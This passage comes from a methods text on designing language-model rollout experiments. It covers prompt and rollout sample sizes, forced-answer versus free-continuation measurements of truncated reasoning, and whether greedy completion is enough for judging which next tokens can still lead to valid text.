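The next table applies this to a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, assuming that differences between prompts account for 30 per cent of the variance in outcomes and that the prompts' rates in the two arms have a correlation of 0.8.

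| Design | Prompts per arm | Rollouts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each arm, one rollout each | 680 | 680 |
| Different prompts in each arm, ten rollouts each | 250 | 2,500 |
| Same prompts in both arms, one rollout each | 520 | 520 |
| Same prompts in both arms, ten rollouts each | 90 | 910 |

Using the same prompts in both arms helps because much of the variation between prompts cancels out. Sampling each prompt several times makes sense when prompts are scarce, but it always takes more rollouts in total for the same precision. If the researcher wants to know only about those particular prompts, variation between prompts no longer adds to the error, and only the total number of rollouts matters.

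The crossed design adds another level of clustering, because several continuations share each opening. Ten continuations of each of 68 openings are not 680 independent rollouts, especially when the opening strongly influences the outcome.

### Forcing the answer early

Cutting long reasoning short and appending a phrase that forces an answer takes less compute than sampling free continuations, but it can change the measurement. Wang and Zhu (2026) show how much in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*. They cut models' written reasoning after the first 10 per cent and continued it in two ways. In the forced version, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, then decoded greedily for at most 64 tokens. In the free version, they sampled eight continuations without adding anything.

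| Model | MATH-500, free | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, free | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking mode | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking mode | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions. The free-continuation figures are approximate. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, the paper gives 70, 75 and 82 per cent in different places, and these figures don't always measure the same thing. The paper's headline figure is that forcing fails on 42 per cent of the problems that free continuation can solve. This also seems too low, because the 208 failures listed are 42 per cent of all 500 problems, but about 59 per cent of the roughly 350 that passed the free test.

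One problem was to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 99 − 100. All eight free continuations gave the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. In a test on 100 problems, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode got between 5 and 41 per cent correct, depending on which of five wordings was used to demand an answer. The gap between free and forced answers shrank with longer prefixes, from 54 points when the prefix contained 10 per cent of the reasoning to about 5 points at 70 per cent.

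Wang and Zhu conclude that the models know the answer before they can say it, but their control makes it likely that the models simply solve the problem after the cut, during the free continuation. Without any of the earlier reasoning, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode reached 87.6 per cent by majority vote on the MATH-500 problems it could solve, compared with 89.0 per cent for free continuations from the 10 per cent prefix, so the prefix contributed little. The free continuations averaged about 2,300 tokens, while the forced version allowed 64.

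A forced answer shows what the model produces when interrupted, while a free continuation shows where the text will probably end up. Using the same forced phrase in all four cells of a crossed experiment doesn't remove this difference. If the intervened model reasons more briefly, a cut after 50 tokens comes later in its argument than in the original model's, so its forced answers may be better even when its finished answers are not.

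### One greedy continuation or several samples

Letting each opening continue freely only once, with greedy decoding, takes less compute. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the result when measuring which next tokens can still lead to a valid text. They forced a candidate token, let the model complete the text greedily, and had another model judge its grammar and sense. Sometimes an unlikely token led to a valid text. After "In", the fragment "ebriated" led to a story beginning "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which the judge gave full marks.

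They then replaced each token's greedy completion with ten sampled ones. They used the new labels to recalculate precision (the share of retained tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that remain reachable) at different cutoffs in the model's ranking of tokens. The curves hardly changed, so greedy completion was adequate for this purpose.

The result covers only whether a token can lead to valid text, and similar curves don't show that every token kept its label. An outcome whose rate differs by 5 points, such as 10 versus 15 per cent of rollouts, is a harder case. Greedy decoding hides shifts smaller than the margin between the top two tokens, as the first section explained, so it could miss the whole effect.
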